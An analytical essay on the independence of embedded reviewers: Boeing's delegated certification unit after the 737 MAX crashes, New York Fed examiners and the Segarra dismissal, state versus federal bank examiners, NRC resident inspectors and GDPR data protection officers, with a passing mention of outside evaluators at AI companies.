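Boeing employees certify aircraft for the FAA under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, which Congress ordered after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, describes a unit of more than 1,000 people within the company. Unit members approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. While they do this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it.

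Suppose Boeing's engineers redesign a hinge. They write up the evidence that it meets the FAA's rules, and a unit member with the right expertise checks their analysis, perhaps watches a test, and either accepts the evidence or sends it back. Later, another unit member compares a finished aircraft with the approved design. If the two don't match, that member should refuse to sign, and the aircraft stays at the factory until someone fixes the discrepancy.

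Under an older system, the FAA appointed company engineers and inspectors individually. The manufacturer paid them, but FAA staff supervised their certification work and received their findings. A 2005 rule expanded the FAA's power to authorise a whole organisation instead, and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Boeing then selected the unit's members and managed their certification work, while the FAA mainly oversaw the unit as a whole.

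Boeing paid these reviewers under both systems, but the change weakened their direct contact with someone outside the company who could support them if they refused an approval. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that, before the post-crash reforms, unit members with a concern often saw no obvious way to reach anyone at the FAA who would listen.

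There is a good case for delegation. The people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that built it, and they can spot a problem while the design is still easy to change. The FAA would also struggle to do the work itself. According to Aviation Week, delegated units routinely handle over 90% of the certification work on large airliners, measured by the number of plans and the items each plan requires. By that count, the FAA would have at least ten times as much to review if it took everything back, although some items take much longer than others. The 2024 panel found that the FAA already had trouble keeping experienced staff to oversee Boeing's unit. Government employees may also feel pressure from industry. One said the message was "Don't rock the boat with Boeing" in a survey of the FAA's safety staff that Shepardson reported for Reuters.

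### The 2016 survey

Boeing surveyed its unit members, the employees who certify aircraft for the regulator, in November 2016, while it was certifying the 737 MAX. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published them in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by its Democratic staff.

More than 520 people responded to the survey, and 39% of them believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% said it had happened more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, told colleagues in a letter that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

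Unit members blamed heavy workloads, schedules and their dual role as Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's representatives. The dual role could do harm even if nobody pressed them to approve anything. An engineer who has spent a year helping to make a system work may sincerely conclude that it complies, and would then report no pressure in a survey.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. If so, the main problem was not that people didn't know the procedure. His chief engineer, John Hamilton, added that Boeing trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it. Neither answer explains why so many people felt pressured. The 39% figure does not show how many of them yielded to the pressure, or how many would have called an ordinary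 argument about a deadline "undue pressure".

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 passengers and crew. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The House Committee found that Boeing engineers had asked in June 2016 whether pilots would struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly. Their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not address them adequately.

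The committee also described several cases in which unit members did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that in some of these cases, a unit member raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA. These members were willing to question their colleagues' work, but they may have feared going over their managers' heads or may have accepted their colleagues' reassurances.

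Boeing's production staff were also under pressure. In June 2018, Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted employees were "either deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes", and recommended a temporary halt to production. When he later said that the military would stop in such conditions, the programme head replied, by Pierson's account, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson did not certify aircraft, and the committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to the crashes, but unit members had to decide whether to reject aircraft in the same factory.

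### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. FAA rules already required Boeing to keep interference from affecting unit members' work. The Act also made it unlawful for individual supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners to interfere, so that the FAA could fine them personally. Interference includes harassment, berating or threats intended to influence a unit member's decision, and other duties that conflict with certification work.

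Unit members must report interference to an office their company designates, which must investigate and pass the reports to the FAA. The Act also forbids companies to stop unit members from talking to the FAA. It requires the FAA to approve new members and assign advisers to the units. Tom Galantowicz, who led Boeing's unit, told Aviation Week in 2022 that the FAA had matched every member with an adviser. These pairings restore some of the direct contact with the FAA that designees had under the older system.

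The Act is better suited to stopping managers from openly threatening reviewers than from quietly giving a smaller pay rise to a reviewer who raises problems, because a threat is fairly easy to recognise and a small rise could have many explanations. It also left unit members' pay and promotion with Boeing.

Several findings the following year suggested that the problem persisted. Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations* quotes a 2021 inspector general's report, which found that Boeing's process and structure "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of the Boeing employees the FAA surveyed that summer had raised issues of conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases in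 which the FAA alleged undue pressure or interference with unit members. According to Aviation Week, those allegations came from Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina and dated back several years, so they do not show that the Act had failed.

Boeing separated the unit's administration from its design engineers and business divisions in 2021, and created an ombudsperson role for unit members in 2022. That June, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five and asked for better protection against interference.

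### Pay and retaliation after the reorganisation

The expert panel began work in March 2023. Over the next year, its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. They concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". The furlough ranking helps decide who has to take unpaid leave.

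Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders behaved differently towards them or made changes to their assignments that they had not requested. Some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the change "on paper". The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career path also took part in a yearly audit of that engineer's certification work. A reviewer might therefore report separately on the organisation chart but still depend on the operational team's managers.

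Unit members outside Boeing's main sites near Seattle felt less supported, and some felt isolated when making decisions. The French safety specialists Bisbau interviewed had a similar complaint after their company moved them out of headquarters.

FAA staff also told the panel that in some cases Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both unit members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group. An adviser at the FAA is much less useful to a unit member if the adviser's managers can settle the matter with Boeing. The panel asked the FAA to require its managers to consult the oversight team before deciding such disputes.

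Boeing had an anonymous reporting system called Speak Up, but employees doubted that it was really anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, which may be sensible when a manager can fix a problem quickly. However, the managers who decided pay and promotions might also have to investigate reports from within their own chain of command, and this made some employees hesitate to report anything.

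Rules against interference also made some employees reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members, and some regarded any heated discussion as interference. If unit members stop giving engineers early advice, Boeing loses one of the main benefits of having reviewers in the company. The panel sensibly recommended explaining that a unit member can mentor engineers without compromising the review.

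These interviews are good evidence of how pressure reached unit members, but the panel did not count how many of them had changed a finding. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms worked, but Boeing provided none.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing says in its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) that unit members now report to engineering leaders with certification experience, and that it no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who made it. The ombudsperson reports to a committee of the board twice a year. These changes address several of the panel's criticisms, but Boeing's report does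 not explain who now decides unit members' pay or whether they are furloughed.

### The aircraft that a unit member would not approve

In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines totalling $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the violations concerned quality control at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which built 737 fuselages. The violations included actions connected with a January 2024 accident in which a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

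In one case, according to the FAA, a unit member determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards. A Boeing employee outside the unit then pressured the member to sign off on the aircraft anyway, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

The unit member had already recognised the problem, so better training in spotting defects would not have helped. The danger was that the member would withdraw a sound objection. In its announcement, the FAA did not say whether the member signed, what form the pressure took, how the agency learned of it, or what happened to either employee. The case shows that someone tried to influence a certification decision almost three years after the Act, but not whether the protections worked.

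The FAA had taken over final approval of every 737 MAX in 2019, so the unit member's signature was probably for an earlier check. If the member had given in, an FAA inspector might still have caught the defect. The FAA also accused Boeing of presenting two unairworthy aircraft for final approval, but it did not say whether this was one of them.

The case also exposes a possible gap in the Act, whose ban on interference by individuals covers only supervisors. The FAA did not say whether the employee who applied the pressure was a supervisor. A colleague who is not a supervisor but is worried about a late delivery can also pressure a reviewer. The FAA could then still hold Boeing responsible for failing to prevent interference, but it could not fine the colleague under this part of the Act.

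In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty, regretted the January 2024 accident and was still working on its safety culture. It also pointed to a safety and quality plan it introduced in 2024 under FAA oversight.

Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the public did not find out until September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had investigated Boeing, called the fine inadequate and said the company could treat such penalties as "the cost of doing business". The FAA said it had imposed the largest fine the law allowed, so a larger one might require Congress to raise the limit.

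The delay in announcing the payment also matters because unit members are more likely to report pressure if they can see that reports lead to action. Galantowicz had admitted in 2022 that Boeing had not done enough to tell them what it did about their concerns.

### Whether pressure fell

The surveys appear to show a large improvement:

| Survey of unit members | Approximate number of respondents | Reported pressure or interference | Worried about retaliation or other consequences of reporting |
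| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, by Boeing | 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019, by Boeing | 600 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022, by an outside firm | 710 | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| 2023, by an outside firm | Not given | 12.1% | Not given |
| 2024, by an outside firm | 600 | 8.9% | Not given |

The biggest drop came between 2019 and 2022, when Boeing also changed the survey. It hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, which worked with the FAA on the questions. Boeing's 2025 report describes the later figures as the share of people who perceived interference directed at them in the previous 12 months. Neither the House Committee nor Aviation Week mentions a time limit for the earlier surveys. If those surveys asked whether people had ever experienced pressure, they would have produced higher figures even if the level of pressure had stayed the same.

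This could explain much of the drop. If every unit member had a 13.9% chance of encountering interference each year, about 36% would encounter it at least once in three years, which is close to the 2019 figure. But the same people probably encounter it repeatedly, as most of those who reported pressure in 2016 had, so the three-year total would be lower. Some of the improvement is therefore likely to be real, but the surveys don't show how much.

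Another reason for caution is that the FAA's own survey found concerns about conflicts of interest and independence among 35% of respondents in the summer of 2021, less than a year before Boeing's survey found interference at 13.9%. The two surveys probably measured different things, since an engineer can lack independence without having experienced interference in the past year. The problem could also have shrunk that quickly, but this seems less likely.

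The fall from 13.9% in 2022 to 8.9% in 2024 is more convincing, because Boeing presents both as answers to the same question. Roughly 100 respondents reported interference in 2022 and 55 in 2024, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. About a third of the unit did not respond in 2024. For the true rate across the unit to have been 13.9% that year, nearly a quarter of the nonrespondents would have had to encounter interference. That is possible if the most worried members chose not to respond, but it is a lot to assume.

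Boeing surveyed the unit again in 2025 and reported a statistically significant improvement since 2022, but didn't give the new percentage. The response rate had fallen from 71% in 2022 to 62%. Boeing also gave no update on fear of retaliation in its account of these later surveys. That fear is at least as important as interference, because a unit member who expects to suffer for refusing to sign may give in without any interference. In 2022, about 70 more respondents worried about retaliation than reported interference.

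The Spokesman-Review reported that in 2022, 49% of unit members thought interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had become worse. The newspaper described the overall results as not very reassuring.

### Returning the final checks to Boeing

Comparing inspections could be more informative than another survey. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began alternating weeks performing the final checks on 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. In July 2026, the FAA said that both had been making similar findings and that Boeing could resume certifying all of these aircraft. Funk (2026) also reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA made the change mainly so its inspectors could spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

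This is a reasonable use of limited staff, and alternating weeks was a clever test. If unit members had been much more lenient than government inspectors, they should have found fewer problems in similar aircraft. The comparison could detect leniency caused by either fear or sincere agreement with Boeing's production staff. But the FAA's announcement, as Funk reported it, included no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how similar the findings were. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, and they had a strong reason to be strict while the company was trying to win back its authority.

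Production pressure may increase now that the trial has ended. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month after the Alaska Airlines accident and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. The agency could keep the useful part of the trial by rechecking a small random sample of aircraft after unit members have approved them, without telling the members in advance which ones. Surprise rechecks were part of a set of changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, and they would work here even if unit members never reported any pressure.

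## Resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants

A resident inspector works at a bank or nuclear plant but is employed by the agency that regulates it. The company under review can't fire the inspector, rate their performance or set their pay. Boeing had all these powers over the employees who certified its aircraft. Charnock and colleagues cite both industries as precedents for placing outside evaluators in AI companies. But resident inspectors still spend their days among people who want a clean report, and their own bosses may not want a conflict with the company.

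### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), one of twelve regional banks in the US central banking system, supervises some of the largest firms on Wall Street. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to review how its supervisors had performed.

Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and so were slow to press concerns or follow them up. It also described staff who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and a search for consensus that weakened findings as they moved up the organisation. One person told Beim that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen regulatory capture set in.

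Employing examiners outside the bank doesn't reduce their fear of their own bosses. It evidently didn't prevent deference to the banks either, although examiners may have learned that deference from their own managers. Beim relied on interviews after a crisis that everyone knew supervisors had failed to prevent, so hindsight may have sharpened people's memories. He could not count the problems that examiners had seen but not reported.

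The New York Fed (2014) said it had adopted Beim's recommendations in a reorganisation that began in 2011. It put senior officers in charge of supervising each large firm, gave each firm a dedicated team of 12 to 40 people, and hired new specialists. It also said that working across teams and regularly rotating staff "ensure examiner independence", but gave no figures to support this. Some of the changes were meant to produce more frequent and candid conversations with the banks' decision-makers. These conversations should help examiners understand a bank, but they also give the bank more chances to win examiners over.

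### The dismissal of Carmen Segarra

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked at Citigroup and Société Générale, joined the New York Fed as one of its new specialists in October 2011. Her managers assigned her to examine how Goldman Sachs handled conflicts of interest. One deal she looked at was Kinder Morgan's $23 billion purchase of El Paso, a rival energy company. Goldman was advising El Paso while owning a $4 billion stake in Kinder Morgan.

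Segarra's account appears in ProPublica's *NY Fed Fired Examiner Who Took on Goldman*. According to her minutes, Goldman executives told examiners that the bank had no company-wide conflict-of-interest programme. They supplied policies for individual divisions instead. A Federal Reserve guidance letter, SR 08-08, called for firm-wide programmes to manage compliance risks, and Segarra concluded that Goldman's policies fell short.

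In March 2012, Segarra presented her findings to specialists examining other large banks. They agreed with her, according to Segarra and another examiner who was there. A summary of the meeting recommended lowering Goldman's grade for policies and procedures from "satisfactory" to "fair".

Segarra said the resistance came from the New York Fed's own staff. A colleague who specialised in Goldman's business wanted to change her minutes of a meeting. Michael Silva, the senior official supervising Goldman, warned her that people took the quietest examiners most seriously. In a May email to her, he called her repeated statements that Goldman had no policy at all "debatable at best, or alternatively, plainly incorrect".

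By Segarra's account, Silva and his deputy then spent more than half an hour telling her to change her conclusion. She told ProPublica, "They wanted me to falsify my findings." She had secretly recorded many meetings, and excerpts broadcast in September 2014 included Silva urging her to drop the view that Goldman had no policy. She refused in writing, and the New York Fed fired her three business days later.

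The New York Fed said it had dismissed her entirely because of her performance. It pointed out that she had worked there for less than seven months, had never been an examiner before, and had demanded $7 million to settle. It also said that senior members of the team had taken her concerns about Goldman seriously and passed them to their superiors. Silva had told her that the organisation had lost confidence in her ability to follow directions and avoid jumping to conclusions. ProPublica's *NY Fed Asks Court to Dismiss Fired Goldman Examiner’s Lawsuit* reports that the New York Fed's lawyers described the case in court as a disagreement between an employee and more senior colleagues over how to interpret a policy.

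Both sides could be partly right about Goldman. It had some written policies, so Segarra overstated her finding if she said it had "no policy at all", but divisional policies could still fail to meet a requirement for a firm-wide one. A supervisor can reasonably ask an examiner to correct her wording. By Segarra's account, though, Silva wanted her to reverse her conclusion and would not discuss her evidence.

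The New York Fed had several other channels for raising concerns, including an ethics office, a hotline and an internal ombudsman. Segarra also had the support of other specialists, which probably made it easier to stand by her view. But neither the specialists nor the people running those channels decided whether she kept her job. She had no evidence that Goldman played any part in her dismissal, and a bank would not need to be involved if the examiner's own managers wanted to protect their relationship with it.

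### What the courts decided

Segarra sued under a federal law that protects employees of banking agencies who report wrongdoing. District judge Abrams (2014) dismissed the case, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank*, without deciding why the New York Fed had fired her. At that stage, Abrams had to decide whether the law would protect Segarra if her factual claims were true.

The law protects someone who "provided information" about a possible violation of a law or regulation, or about certain other serious wrongs. Abrams ruled that refusing to change a finding does not count as providing information, so the law did not protect the refusal, though a request to change a finding might help prove why an employer had fired somebody. SR 08-08 was guidance without the force of law, so it did not count as a regulation. The law applied to institutions, so Segarra could not use it against Silva and two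 other employees personally.

The Second Circuit's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015), a short order on her appeal, affirmed the dismissal.

The ruling exposed a serious gap in the protection of examiners. Much of their work is judging whether a bank's controls are good enough, often against standards set in guidance. An examiner who reports weak controls may therefore lack the protection given to one who reports a clear breach of a regulation. Abrams acknowledged there might be good policy reasons for a broader law, but thought Congress would have to write it. Congress could close much of the gap by protecting any examiner who makes a finding in good faith or refuses to alter one.

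### Two examiners for the same bank

A much larger study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014), examined whether an examiner's employer affects the result. It compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same US banks between 1996 and 2010.

Simply comparing banks under different regulators would be misleading, because a bank can partly choose its regulator by choosing a state or national charter. If weak banks look for lenient regulators, those regulators will oversee worse banks, and their ratings may look strict.

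The researchers avoided this problem by using a schedule that alternated state and federal examinations. Many state-chartered banks moved to this schedule after a 1994 law encouraged regulators to stop duplicating each other's work. A state team examined the bank, and a federal team followed 12 or 18 months later, depending mainly on the bank's size. The federal team came from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. State and federal teams used the same rating system.

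A bank's health could change from year to year, but it did not determine whether state or federal examiners had the next turn, so across thousands of banks, good and bad years should fall about equally on each agency's turns. A consistent difference between state and federal ratings of the same bank is therefore good evidence that the examiner's agency caused it. Schedules sometimes slipped because of staffing problems or mergers, but leaving out unusually short or long intervals did not change the results.

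Examiners rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks, federal examiners' ratings were on average 0.095 points worse than state examiners', as if they had rated roughly one bank in ten a full point worse. The gap was about a third of the standard deviation of a typical bank's own ratings over time. It was still 0.081 points after the researchers allowed for each bank's size, profits and capital.

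Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades, so state examiners partly reversed federal decisions. The gap was largest for the quality of the bank's management (0.119 points), where examiners have more room for judgement, and smallest for liquidity, the bank's ability to meet demands for cash (0.057 points).

The ratings alone can't show which examiners were right, since the federal ones might have been too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's past gap raised its likelihood of later becoming a "problem bank" by 40%. This is limited evidence that the federal examiners were right, because a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, and strict federal examiners helped decide those ratings. Bank failures are more independent evidence, and the gap was also larger in states where more banks failed. This could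 reflect other differences between the states, but it suggests that the state examiners were missing or excusing real problems.

These examiners visited banks rather than being stationed at them, and most of the banks were small. The banks in the sample that the FDIC helped to examine had average assets of $95 million in 1996. The study therefore shows the effect of working for a different agency, not of working alongside bankers every day.

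### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the gap between federal and state ratings: state examiners cared more about the local economy, lacked resources, or worked for corrupt or captured agencies. They checked whether the gap was larger under conditions that fitted each explanation.

| Factor, when one standard deviation higher | Change in the average gap of about 0.095 | Could easily be chance? |
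| --- | --- | --- |
| State unemployment | +0.054 | No |
| Growth in local house prices | −0.021 | No |
| Number of state examiners per bank | +0.002 | Yes |
| Share of budget spent on training | −0.007 | Yes |
| Share of examiners with over five years' experience | −0.015 | Borderline |
| Share of examiners who later took jobs in finance | −0.026 | No |
| Officials' convictions for corruption | −0.009 | Yes |
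| State and local government spending per person | +0.059 | No |

Concern about the local economy is the best-supported explanation for state examiners' leniency. When unemployment was high, they became even more lenient relative to federal examiners at the same banks. A bank failure can mean fewer jobs and loans in the state, so a state official might sincerely think patience is the better policy, without fearing the bank or hoping for anything from it. But weak banks most need regulators to step in when the economy is bad.

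Weak evidence suggests that states whose examiners had more experience were stricter, but having more examiners per bank made no clear difference. A small, experienced team may therefore do better than a large, inexperienced one.

Agarwal and colleagues collected examiners' online CVs and found less leniency in states where many examiners moved into finance. One might expect the opposite if examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of being hired. They suggest that banks hire good examiners, and that good examiners find more problems. Examiners could also be strict to show future employers how much they know. However, the measure compares whole states, so it could miss an examiner who went easy on one bank in the hope of a job there.

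Agarwal and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is "no support" for corruption. They introduced government spending per person as a possible sign of conditions that favour corruption, and it was one of the strongest predictors in the study. They then reasonably objected that high spending is hard to interpret. Convictions and rankings of state integrity showed no clear relationship, but these measures would probably miss an examiner who had gradually adopted bankers' way of thinking. The summary of the working paper, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), said that capture could explain some of the differences between states. The later version dropped that conclusion but kept the finding that federal examiners were stricter.

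The state agencies also funded their supervision through fees from the banks, and larger banks paid more, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charged nothing for these examinations. State examiners were especially lenient towards larger banks, but the fees may not be the reason. The study had no data on them, and larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. Still, a fixed government salary won't remove all financial pressure on an inspector if the agency's budget depends on keeping the bank as a customer.

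### Living near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. They walk through the plant, watch maintenance and tests, and follow up when equipment fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the programme to 1974.

Federal rules try to give resident inspectors at nuclear plants an employee's access without making them obliged to the plant. The plant must provide office space, with a suggested size of 250 square feet, but the NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment. Once inspectors meet the plant's identification and safety requirements, it must give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. A manager therefore can't keep an inspector away by delaying an invitation, whereas a physician can do so with a hospital ethics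 consultant.

NRC ethics rules restrict employees' investments in nuclear companies, but personal ties are harder to regulate because many plants are in small communities where an inspector will inevitably meet plant workers outside work. The NRC allows inspectors to attend religious services, play sports and help with Scout groups alongside them, as long as the contact is inconsequential. It also encourages inspectors' families to do their fair share of the driving when they share lifts with plant workers. This is sensible because a family that always accepts lifts from a plant manager may start to feel that it owes him something.

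Marriage can create a more direct conflict. If an office assistant's spouse works at the plant, the NRC may need to stop the assistant from typing inspection reports about the spouse's area of work. The assistant has no say in the inspectors' conclusions but could reveal what they plan to inspect.

The NRC also worries about inspectors who are too harsh or who go beyond its rules. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* says that industry feedback and internal reviews showed a need for managers to stay involved in inspections. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 25-004* (2025), the Commission has required staff since 1991 to collect feedback from the companies it regulates. Companies need a way to complain about an unfair inspector, but if managers treat every complaint as a sign of poor performance, the company regains some influence over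 the inspector's career. The NRC could limit this by checking the inspector's evidence before it considers the company's opinion of the visit.

The March 2025 revision of this policy mainly updated its format and clarified existing requirements. It was still in force in August 2026.

### Disagreeing with the regulator

The NRC's traditional dissent procedures let staff challenge a decision at two stages. An employee asked to approve a draft document can refuse and record the reasons, which is called non-concurrence. Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel then examines the objection and advises a senior official, whose decision the employee can appeal.

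These procedures have an advantage over a hotline because they require someone to answer the technical argument. In a case like Segarra's, the examiner could present her evidence to a panel, and her managers would have to give written reasons for rejecting it.

Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the reactors should not run until the owner showed that vital equipment would survive. He filed a non-concurrence and then, in 2013, a differing professional opinion. The NRC concluded that the plant was safe to operate and rejected the opinion in 2014.

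Peck raised his objection and could get it reviewed without the plant's consent, but the agency whose position he was challenging made the final decision. His case also can't show how many other inspectors trusted the procedures enough to use them, since an inspector who expects to lose, or to become known as difficult, may never file an objection.

The NRC came under political pressure in 2025. In May, President Trump ordered it to speed up reactor licensing and revise its reactor oversight to reduce unnecessary burdens. In June, he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Neither step targeted resident inspectors, but their careers depend on the NRC. If its leaders became less willing to confront the industry, inspectors could feel the pressure through their own managers, much as Segarra said she did.

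### What rotation gains and costs

The NRC limits a resident inspector to seven years at one site, whether it is a plant that makes nuclear fuel (NRC, 2019) or a reactor. An inspector who knows they will leave has less reason to protect friendships at the plant, and a newcomer may question a leaking valve that everybody else has stopped noticing.

Seven years is a long time if capture can begin within weeks, as Beim's interviewee thought. A shorter limit would bring in new inspectors more often but waste more of what they learn. If a new inspector needs a year to learn a plant, that year takes up about 14% of a seven-year posting but 33% of a three-year one. During that year, they may miss problems their predecessor would have recognised immediately.

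A handover can reduce this loss. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out how departing inspectors pass on their duties, so that newcomers know the site well enough to inspect it and respond to an emergency. At fuel plants, the NRC (2026) aims for about three months of overlap. But departing inspectors can pass on their assumptions too, including which alarms they believe are harmless. The newcomer could spend a few days inspecting alone and writing down concerns before hearing the predecessor's opinions.

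The NRC also requires resident inspectors at fuel plants to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. This takes little time and lets them see whether practices they have come to accept would seem strange elsewhere. A visitor from another plant could also help them notice such practices.

Moving inspectors between similar plants would preserve more of what they know. The Union of Concerned Scientists' article, by a former NRC instructor, describes a new employee with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor whom the agency put to work on another. It also cites a survey in which 19% of respondents felt that the NRC did not properly consider expertise and background when assigning resident inspectors.

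There is little direct evidence that rotating individual inspectors makes them stricter. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not prevent widespread false reports. The American bank study compared agencies that took turns, so it did not test the effect of moving individual examiners. It found that more experienced examiners tended to be stricter, which is mildly reassuring about long careers but does not show how long an examiner should stay at one bank.

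The bank study also suggests that having regulators take turns can weaken supervision. Before alternation began, state and federal regulators both oversaw these banks in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks with similar ones whose supervision had not changed, and found that the alternating banks' ratings became about 0.08 points more favourable after the switch. These banks also reported fewer bad loans. Alternation saved time and money, but the stricter agency supervised the banks only half as often.

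Overlapping postings would avoid some of this problem for resident inspectors. If a site has two inspectors and the NRC replaces them several years apart, one always knows the plant while the other is still new enough to be surprised by it. The inspectors would also have to be free to disagree with each other, because a newcomer whose senior colleague writes their performance rating may soon learn to stop asking questions.

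## Data protection officers and the legal ban on penalising them

A data protection officer checks whether an organisation handles people's personal data lawfully. Most officers are employees of the organisation they check, just as the people who certify Boeing's aircraft work for Boeing. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, forbids organisations from dismissing or penalising officers for doing their job.

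The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It requires public authorities to appoint an officer, except for courts when they are judging cases. A private organisation must appoint one if its core business involves monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or handling sensitive information such as health or criminal records on a large scale. Others may appoint one voluntarily. By 2023, more than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer, according to research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR.

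Suppose a hospital wants software that uses patients' records to predict who will miss an appointment. If this could put patients' privacy at high risk, the hospital has to write an impact assessment and ask its data protection officer for advice. The officer might find that the software reads psychiatric notes it doesn't need, and recommend excluding them. The hospital makes the decision, and the officer can't block it. But the officer can consult the national authority, which can order the hospital to comply with the law.

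### What Article 38 requires

Under Article 38 of the GDPR, *Position of the data protection officer*, the hospital in this example must involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner", which should mean before it buys the software. It must give the officer the resources and the access to data that the job requires. Nobody may instruct the officer how to do the job, for instance by telling them to rate the risk as low, and the hospital may not dismiss or penalise them for their advice. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, not through the IT director who ordered the software. The officer may have other duties only if they don't conflict with the role, so the IT director could not be the officer.

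Officers therefore have a separate reporting line, protection from dismissal and a second channel to a regulator. They don't have stop authority, and their employer still sets their pay and can write their performance rating, as long as it doesn't use either to punish them.

The ban is broader than the US banking law that failed to protect Carmen Segarra at the New York Fed, because it covers anything a data protection officer does as part of the job. That should include refusing to change a finding.

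### Two dismissals in Germany

In January 2018, the German company Leistritz hired a head of legal affairs, whom the courts call LH, and about two weeks later it also made her its data protection officer. In July, it gave her notice, saying that a restructuring would move its legal and data protection work to outside providers. Under German law, a company required to have a data protection officer could end that person's employment only for "just cause", meaning facts serious enough to justify firing someone without notice. The lower courts held that the restructuring was not just cause, so the termination was invalid.

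Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a country could protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does. The GDPR forbids dismissing officers for performing their tasks, while the German rule applies whatever the reason for the dismissal. The CJEU ruled in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022) that countries may go further, because general job protection is a matter of social policy, where they are free to set stricter rules. But a national law may not force an organisation to keep an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or does not do the job as the GDPR requires.

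The GDPR doesn't define "dismissed" or "penalised", so the court gave the words their everyday meaning. An organisation may not make any decision that ends officers' duties, puts them at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, if the decision relates to their work as officers. The ban covers outside contractors as well as employees.

The other case concerned FC, who had worked for X-FAB Dresden since 1993 and chaired its works council, which represents employees. In 2015, X-FAB and several related companies also made him their data protection officer. In December 2017, they removed him at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia. He sued to keep the post and won in two lower courts. X-FAB argued that nobody could properly hold both roles.

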